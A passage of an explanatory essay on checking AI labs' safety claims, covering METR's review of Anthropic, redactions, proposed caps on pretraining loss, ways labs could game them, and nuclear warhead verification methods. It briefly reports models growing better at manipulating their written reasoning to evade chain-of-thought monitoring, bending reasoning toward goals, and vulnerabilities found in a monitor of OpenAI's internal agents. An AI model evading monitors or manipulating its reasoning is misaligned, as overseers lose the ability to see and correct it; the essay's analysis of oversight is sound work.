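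METR's past conduct is also evidence that it is willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Among other faults, the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, and that it was relying partly on its own tests of the model.

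### The case for publishing the evidence

Before the November assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an evaluator's verdict is much less useful than the evidence behind it. She was giving her own views, not METR's. She thinks companies do not yet make claims about losing control of AI that are precise enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. In her view, evaluators should mostly investigate and publish what they find so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Those scientists would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgement calls.

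One reason she gives is that labs learn how rivals handle safety mainly from what those rivals publish, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Another is that scientists outside the labs have different incentives, since they would suffer from a disaster but gain much less from fast AI development. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluator, which makes it harder for a company to pick a friendly one. Her example is METR's report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She says a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could.

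The November assessment is a hard case for her view. Evidence about a safety failure can often be published without helping competitors much, but evidence about how a lab speeds up its research is more or less a set of instructions for them. She accepts that redactions to protect companies' intellectual property will make transparency imperfect, so the disagreement with Anthropic is over how much to remove, which only people who have seen the material can judge.

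METR has done something close to this before. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement is very useful to readers because it means the published evidence can support the argument. In November METR had to write nearly the opposite, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

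A sealed deposit could make up for part of the loss. METR could place the unredacted report with a third party, publish a hash of it immediately, and release the text after two years or when Anthropic agreed it was no longer sensitive. Readers could then check whether the evidence had justified the conclusions, and METR would know this in advance. Some secrets may not have to be kept for two years. In December Anthropic published figures on its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text.

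METR should add a long random string to the report before hashing it, and keep the string secret until the release. Otherwise, if Anthropic removed only a number from a paragraph, a rival could try every likely value in the gap, hash the text each time and see which result matched. For a figure between 1.00 and 9.99, that would take at most 900 attempts, which a laptop would finish in far less than a second.

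### Anthropic's October terms and OpenAI's November terms

On October 15, two weeks before METR finished its work, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic compared the six METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

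The November assessment probably did not run under these terms, at least for most of the time, because METR had started nine weeks before the announcement. The right to remove any non-public information is also much broader than a right to narrow redactions, and Anthropic's freedom to decline data requests does not fit well with employee-like access. If the terms did apply, "narrow" would have to include removing most of the key evidence, and the promise would mean very little.

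A smaller METR review from the same weeks had yet another set of terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but its feedback led to minor changes. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the October access, and expected the terms of later reviews to differ.

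The review that Anthropic could have suppressed was published intact, while the assessment with deeper access lost most of its best evidence. The material each reviewer saw explains this better than the formal terms do. A reviewer who reads one report learns few secrets, but one who spends 11 weeks with training data learns many, so the company will want to remove more of what she writes. Deeper access therefore makes full publication harder, and the first reports from the six embedded staff will show whether Anthropic's October terms can deliver both.

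OpenAI already had outsiders test its models before release, including testing GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking and deception. It went further in November 2026, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

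A company finds it harder to pressure four assessors with different funders and reputations than one. But an agreed scope can divide the company into parts so that no assessor can see how they fit together. OpenAI's power to redact "confidential" information also looks broader than Anthropic's narrow redactions. Almost everything inside an AI lab is confidential, so the word limits OpenAI only if the agreements define it tightly.

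### Who pays, who grants access and who can end it

METR has weaker financial ties to the companies it evaluates than Guidehouse had to Meta, which paid it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from those companies, but it does accept free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. At Anthropic it used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny, and METR says on its website that it also uses tokens from the companies for its research and engineering. The tokens are a benefit, though a smaller one than a consulting fee. Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

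Few organisations can meet the operational part. METR can refuse Anthropic's money, but it cannot do this work without Anthropic's data. Its plan for regular assessments of the whole industry, described in a November 2025 progress report, also relies on partnerships with the companies. METR acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It cannot easily replace a lab that shuts it out, because only a handful of companies build such models.

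Careers are another tie between METR and Anthropic. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This is a sensible remedy, but the problem will persist because the pool of experts is small, as with Grossman's appointment in *Rio Tinto*, and frontier labs want to hire the people who can assess them.

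The weakest point is that the company under review can end the work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A special master could have gone to the judge. METR could only tell the public, which it did. Readers can draw only cautious conclusions from this, since a company might drop such a check because the answer was embarrassing or because compute figures are among its most sensitive secrets.

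Unlike a bank examiner, METR depends on the company it reviews for access. An examiner works for the government agency that supervises the bank, so a bank that sent her home would be in trouble with that agency. Anthropic gave METR its access and can presumably withdraw it, though doing so would probably bring some bad publicity. Repairs are also hard to check once access ends. During a three-week exercise, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

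### The auditors due by December 31

The US government has pushed for something like these arrangements, without making them compulsory. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, and in early December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates:

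| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

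These dates apply only to hiring an auditor. The audit itself has no deadline, and none of the five promises covers what the auditor may see or publish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that lets the company veto the report.

Anthropic and OpenAI may feel they have largely done this already. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and said the pledge was to work with outside "auditors or evaluators". But METR does not accept payment, so a company cannot hire it in the usual sense, and a donor-funded group of its size could not embed staff in all six companies. Some of the six will probably turn to consulting firms, which have enough staff but will want to keep the companies as clients.

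The schedule creates another difficulty, because the AI companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for their safety controls are due. Each company's standards are also internal. Unless the auditors help write them, they will start work with nothing definite to audit against. Guidehouse could verify Meta's results because the two sides had settled the targets first.

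## Proposed limits on pretraining loss at rival labs

METR examined one company that had invited it in. A limit that several competing labs promise to keep is harder to check, because each lab is inspected and also wants assurance about the others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit on November 22, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, links the timing to METR's assessment of Anthropic and to the news, two days earlier, that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

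In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that labs should track how well their models predict text, and he publishes OpenAI's own record as a first step. He also proposes that developers adopt common limits based on this measure and others, and commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

### What the number measures

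Labs train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pretraining loss scores only the first stage. Researchers run the pretrained model on N tokens of text that it has never seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

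L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed collection of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training because training on a text makes a model predict it too well. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the main points on OpenAI's scale. The last column is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as labs normally do.

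| Point on the scale | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37 percent |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47 percent |
| Where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) plots OpenAI's figures for 13 models and fits a line with one bend. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one, so a limit in that range could start to bind soon.

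Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the curve's figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

The milestone is much vaguer than the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning. In September, Pachocki (2026) had explained in *An Alien Mind* why this method is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and they are better at manipulating what they write. Better pretraining also makes them smarter without any written reasoning. This last reason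 is a good argument for using loss, because a fall in loss is a rough warning that written reasoning will reveal less. But nobody has defined what would count as a successor, so a neutral cannot certify that the milestone has been reached.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) is eager to work on shared measures but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The two companies' loss values cannot be compared because each lab measures on its own code and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves.

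He also showed that models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his figures. The ability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark average that METR used.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
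| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equals about a year and a half of progress, and it came almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates a rough minimum for its capability but no maximum. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had raised a similar objection to laws that use the scale of pretraining to decide which models to regulate.

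The comparison slightly understates the case for a cap. GPT-4.5 never had the reinforcement learning that made o3 strong, and a better pretrained model may be a better starting point for it. If so, a cap would eventually slow gains from reinforcement learning too. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to measure how much a cap would slow progress, using open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. On that estimate, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to the leading labs, particularly if a cap left them with no other way to improve.

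Kaplan expects labs under a cap to put more effort into reinforcement learning, possibly on smaller pretrained models, and thinks this may be more dangerous. Pachocki gave one of the better reasons to agree in his September essay, where he wrote that a seemingly well-behaved model can learn to bend its reasoning to reach a goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most of these objections but still support a cap. Because the cap wouldn't cover progress after pretraining, they favor adding further limits, which they think would be easier to agree on once a first real standard existed. They worry more that labs would keep finding better training methods while the cap held. Labs could apply these all at once if the cap ended, or the methods could be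 stolen in the meantime. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also argues that labs could use the time to develop better methods.

Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's review at Anthropic showed how uncertain that estimate can be. Loss is a much narrower measure, but someone can compute it in an afternoon.

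### How a lab could cheat on its own score

A lab under a cap wants its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns probability zero to every Z in the test, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite.

A subtler trick would be to reserve 5 percent of the probability in every prediction for tokens that never occur in the test. The probability of each correct token would then be 0.95 times what it was, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.68, well inside Pachocki's window, would score 0.73. The lab could later remove the reserve with a line of code and recover the original model.

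Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating. A lab might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to adopt an unusual tokenizer, and either could change the loss. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little more to see whether hidden ability returns. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan thinks regulatory scrutiny might also deter manipulation.

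### A test set that no lab has seen

Pachocki does not name anyone to judge compliance with his proposal, although his September essay had mentioned auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set, but they do not describe how it would work. The arrangement below, which borrows from the escrowed seed set, is an illustration that neither lab has proposed.

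The neutral intermediary buys unpublished code and prose from companies with no ties to any lab and keeps it sealed. Every lab's model is tested on the same text, so no lab can choose material that its model predicts badly or train the model to do badly on that material alone. To raise its measured loss, a lab would have to make its model worse at predicting text in general, which would also make it less capable unless the lab has a trick like the 5 percent reserve.

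Before any lab submits a model, the neutral publishes a hash of the test set, the scoring program, the limit and a long random string. When the neutral retires the test set, it releases all four, and the labs can confirm that every model was scored on the same test against the same limit. Without the hash, a lab whose model failed could accuse the neutral of swapping in easier text for that model.

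A loss limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's code can't be applied directly to different text, because some texts are harder to predict than others. The neutral intermediary could translate the limit to a new set of text by first scoring several models on it whose losses OpenAI has already published. It would have to repeat this for every new set.

Tokenizers need a correction as well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. The neutral can multiply the loss per token by the number of tokens and divide by the number of characters, which do not depend on the tokenizer. Here are two invented labs scored on the same million characters:

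| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250,000 | 320,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total loss over the text | 200,000 | 224,000 |
| Loss per character | 0.200 | 0.224 |

A limit of 0.75 per token would stop lab B but let lab A continue, even though lab A's model predicts the text better. Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for this is not hard, and they seem to be right.

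Since the lab will not share its model and the neutral will not share its text, they could meet at a computer with no network connection in the lab's building. The lab loads the pretrained model, and the neutral loads the text and the scoring program. The computer compares the score with the limit and shows the result as one word, and then both sides watch while somebody wipes the machine. The lab also leaves a hash of the model's weights so that an auditor could later identify which model was tested.

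The neutral intermediary announces only whether the model stayed within the limit. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the exact values gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. A single yes reveals far less, but ten tests against well-chosen limits could narrow the possible range of a lab's loss to about a thousandth of its original width, so the parties would have to fix the limit and the number of attempts in advance.

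The test set also has to be large enough. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, a test set of 100,000 tokens gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.012, which is a month of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. A million tokens gives a margin of about 0.004, or nine days. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real margins would be wider.

### Models that never reach the machine

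The neutral can score only what the lab submits. A lab could withhold its best model, or submit a copy saved halfway through training, and the hash would still match the model the neutral tested. Someone could swear that the submission was complete, as Midjourney's staff must for their sample, but no court would enforce the oath unless the labs provided for that in a contract.

Outsiders would struggle to detect an undisclosed model from the amount of computing a lab buys. Faisal reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had estimated. Such a run is easier to hide in a large company's ordinary workload. Evaluators embedded in the lab would have a better chance of finding it, and Kaplan wants them to verify the measures on models that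 nobody outside the lab can use.

A truthful pass would also give no information about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would all have received the same result at nearly any limit. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A strict cap on loss during those years would have stopped very little of what the company did.

### The antitrust problem

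A lab can slow down on its own. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. Legal trouble begins when rivals agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to agreements among competitors to limit output. Good motives are a limited defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

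On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements alone seem weak evidence of a conspiracy, since executives may reach the same opinion for the same reasons. A signed agreement on a common limit would be much stronger evidence.

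The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and under his plan the government would help the labs coordinate. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed federal standards but saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption before dealing with safety.

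Antitrust law also restricts the exchange of sensitive data between competitors, so a neutral helps only if it releases very little. Agri Stats, a company that gathered figures from chicken producers and sent back detailed reports, became a defendant in the Broiler Chicken litigation, and the Justice Department sued it in 2023. A neutral that circulated every lab's loss to the others would look uncomfortably similar. Releasing only a single yes or no is safer, and the labs would not need to discuss their models with each other. But the agreement to stop at the limit would remain a larger problem, which only a law, a government order or a formal exemption would reliably solve.

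### Talks on a standards body

An industry body with government backing might be able to run the test and enforce the result. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a US-led organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private body, supervised by a federal agency, that licenses American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them.

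FINRA's members fund it, so an AI version would have the same weakness as any reviewer hired by the company it reviews. Unlike METR, it could punish a lab that failed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change how companies behave. She would add measurement standards, a way to report failures outside the company, a duty to fix them and a clear division of responsibilities.

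Testing before deployment would come too late for a limit on pretraining, because labs use new models in their own research well before launch. The neutral intermediary would need to score the model on the day pretraining finished, and ideally while it was still training, since a lab that has already exceeded the limit can only promise not to use the model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require labs to admit outside evaluators during development, which suits this purpose better than testing before deployment.

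Elon Musk has suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test each other's models before release. This would remove the neutral intermediary and give each lab's unreleased model to the competitors who most want to copy it. A US-led body would avoid that, but it would have no authority over the Chinese companies, and an American lab that stopped at a limit could not know whether the Chinese companies had stopped too.

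## Nuclear warhead inspection without revealing the design

Governments have worked for decades on how to check a rival's promises about nuclear warheads, which are even more secret than AI models. Suppose Russia promises to dismantle 500 warheads. American inspectors will want to confirm that the objects entering the dismantling plant are real warheads, not dummies, but Russia will not let them look inside.

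Treaties between the two countries have mostly avoided this problem. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains that the agreements limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can count because each belongs to a missile silo, a submarine or a bomber. A warhead in storage has no such marker, and an inspector would see only a sealed container.

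The inspector could find out what is in the container by measuring radiation. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a beam of neutrons sent through the container would produce an image much like an X-ray. But those measurements would also reveal the weapon's composition and shape, which the inspected party, called the host in this literature, wants to keep secret. Even if the host were willing to show the design to a foreign inspector, it might have no right to, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons to help other states make them.

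Persbo and Bjorningstad conclude that inspectors have to accept some uncertainty. Only opening a weapon and checking it against a clear guide could remove that uncertainty, and doing so would reveal the design.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to design a system for checking material from nuclear weapons. The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, would be the neutral intermediary. The United States had already placed 12 tonnes of uranium and plutonium under IAEA inspection in 1993 but could withdraw them at will, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project for all six years. The new arrangement would be permanent and cover objects whose form was still secret.

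The negotiators agreed that the IAEA would accept secret objects containing plutonium without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. The IAEA could have tried to prove much more, by following warheads from the moment crews took them off their missiles or by confirming that each object was a warhead of a particular model. The limited goal made the work far easier, because a host that submitted a fake made of real weapons plutonium would still be giving up the plutonium.

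They also had to decide how much cheating the checks must catch, and assumed that a host secretly taking back about 1 percent of the stock could matter strategically. As with Midjourney's records, a random sample of about 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty container.

The inspectors could not simply open the containers, however. The negotiators first looked for an instrument that was incapable of picking up anything secret, but found none. They chose an information barrier, a sealed system that measures everything, compares the results with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. A container would pass if:

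- it held plutonium
- it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is true of weapons plutonium in both countries
- the mass of plutonium was above a minimum agreed for that site

Under the plan, sealed containers would then go into a plant that converted the plutonium to a form containing no secrets, and the IAEA would use its ordinary methods to measure everything that came out. Once a year, inspectors would go inside to check that nobody was stockpiling warhead parts or had made an undeclared opening in the walls. They could therefore account for the material without watching the conversion.

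By November 2001 the two countries had almost agreed on a model contract with the IAEA. Then the new Bush administration withdrew American support for a disarmament agenda that included the project, and the Putin government was also less interested than its predecessor. Shea later wrote in a conference abstract that the two governments decided to "call it a success, and walk away." They ended the project in 2002.

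According to the project's final report, the working group had found "no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. Shea had every reason to agree, but he also acknowledges that significant practical issues remained, and the negotiators had not discussed specific agreements for the conversion plants. The claim also applies only to the modest job the group had chosen. It had shown how to check plutonium, but had deliberately left open whether the plutonium came from a warhead.

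### Attributes and templates

The three plutonium tests are an attribute check, in which the two sides agree on a few properties that are not secret and the instrument confirms them. It has the large practical advantage of not needing a genuine warhead for comparison. But the host knows the limits, so it knows exactly how far it can cheat and still pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the agreed minimum is 500 grams, set low to hide the real amount. The host could put 600 grams in each container and keep 3.4 kilograms. After 100 containers, all of which would pass, it would have kept 340 kilograms.

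A template check compares the object's whole radiation pattern with that of a reference warhead. It would detect the missing 3.4 kilograms and could distinguish one model of warhead from another. But the pattern is highly secret, so an electronic version of the check still needs an information barrier. The inspector also has to be sure that the reference is a real warhead.

### Neither side trusts the machine

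An information barrier has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or a memory that somebody reads later. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light for any object. Glaser and colleagues call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Each side wants to keep the device, since whoever holds it can tamper with it.

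The two sides can design the device together, so that both know what it should contain. They can also build it from simple parts, because a hidden function is harder to spot in a complicated machine. As a third safeguard, the host can supply several identical devices, say ten, and the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged one, the rigging goes undetected only if she picks that device for the measurement, a chance of 1 in 10. If the host rigged two or more, she will dismantle at least one of them. This assumes that she would recognise a rigged device when she took it apart, which is far from certain if the change is inside a chip.

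The inspector normally can't take home the device that measured the warhead, because it might still hold secret data. Choosing devices at random also helps with this, because the ones she examines have never been near a warhead.

### Britain and Norway

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began jointly building an information barrier. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), no such pair of countries had tried this before. A germanium detector records gamma rays, and an electronic unit checks whether they match the declared material. The unit shows a green or red light, then deletes the data. The two countries used ordinary commercial components to make the unit easy to inspect. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap out any module, then take the removed one away to check. After the measurement, the inspector can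 examine every module except the one that processed the data.

Britain and Norway tested two prototypes of the barrier in June 2009, in a mock dismantling plant in Norway. The countries swapped roles to reduce the risk of passing on real secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and British experts played inspectors from "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Over several days the hosts took the bomb apart and moved its core from one sealed container to another, and the barrier gave the correct green light all four times.

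Much of the work went into procedures outside the barrier. The inspectors had to show that nobody had swapped the core overnight, so they sealed the containers and rooms and mixed glitter into the adhesive on each seal. The glitter forms a random pattern that is very hard to copy, and they compared photographs of it to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

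Both teams ended with high confidence, but Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that none of the checks could show that the object was the declared bomb. They call this the initialization problem. A green light meant that the container held the right kind of radioactive material, and every later conclusion depended on the first container having held a warhead. The host had also supplied the equipment for the secure area, and the inspectors only pretended to authenticate it.

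In a second, less friendly exercise in December 2010, Norway was the inspecting party at a site belonging to Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, where the hosts had instructions to put security first. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work or whether the host could fool the detector, and that they left without a plan for using it. Britain and Norway are close allies, so the obstacles would probably be greater between rivals.

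The same paper distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's motives, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts can mistake trust for confidence, so there is good reason for caution about the high confidence reported in 2009, when the inspectors called their hosts "exemplary".

The team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. After that, it could determine in a laboratory whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a limit. The team also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code to see which version would be easier to authenticate. A high-level program is easier to read, but the inspector must also trust the compiler that translates it into machine code. The two governments still described the barrier as a research tool.

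### Detectors that start partly full

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that needs no barrier, because the instrument never records the secret that a barrier would hide. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game. Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number. Suppose each holds 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket. He then counts 100 in both, as Alice had promised, which supports her claim without revealing how many marbles were in each cup. If the cups held 30 and 25, she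 would need buckets of 70 and 75 to reach 100 in both, and half the time Bob would pair them wrongly and count 95 and 105.

In an inspection, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The host sends a beam through the object, and an array of detectors on the far side counts the neutrons that get through at each point. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The tubes have no electronics to rig or bug. The bubbles also remain in the gel, so the host can expose the tubes to neutrons beforehand and the inspection adds to the existing count.

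The two sides first agree on a number called N_max, the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead will add to each detector and preloads the difference. Here is an invented example with an N_max of 1,000:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded by the host | 600 | 750 | 400 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 400 | 250 | 600 |
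| Total for the genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by a fake | 400 | 350 | 600 |
| Total for the fake | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives a flat image, which the inspector could have predicted before she arrived. The fake lets too many neutrons through at detector B. Neutron counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, here about 32. An excess of 100 is therefore about three standard deviations.

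The random variation in the counts could also leak the secret. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in detector A every time, only the 400 added by the warhead would vary, and the totals would have a standard deviation of 20. After enough inspections, an inspector could notice that the totals were too steady and infer the 400. The host must therefore let the preload vary in the same natural way. The totals then vary exactly as they would with no warhead in the beam, so the inspector learns nothing from the variation either.

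Everything still depends on the inspector's choice, as it does for Bob. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would run:

1. The host makes a batch of detectors. The inspector chooses some for the inspection and can take the rest home to test.
2. The host preloads one set of detectors for each object, with the inspector out of the room. One of the objects is the reference warhead.
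3. The inspector names the angle of the objects and the energy of the neutrons. The host brings the sets for that combination, and she decides at random which set goes with which object.
4. The host turns on the beam, and each side measures its output with its own instrument.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. The inspector can then ask the host to clear some detectors by compressing them and expose them again, to confirm that they work.

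Suppose the host presents nine fakes and one real reference warhead, with nine preloads made to match the fakes. The trick works if the inspector happens to give the one honest preload to the reference, a chance of 1 in 10. Otherwise at least one object gets the wrong preload, and the host escapes only if the test misses the mismatch. For n objects and a probability β of missing a mismatch, the host's chance of escaping is at most:

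1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β of 10 percent, a cheating host has a 19 percent chance of escaping detection. A second round with fresh detectors would reduce this to about 4 percent. Cheating also risks revealing the host's secrets, because a mismatched preload produces an image that is not flat.

### The test with metal cubes

The 2014 proposal rested on computer simulations. In an earlier version, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated a standard test object with its tungsten rings replaced by lead. With readings from 60 to 65 detectors, a test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine objects missed the swap less than 1 percent of the time.

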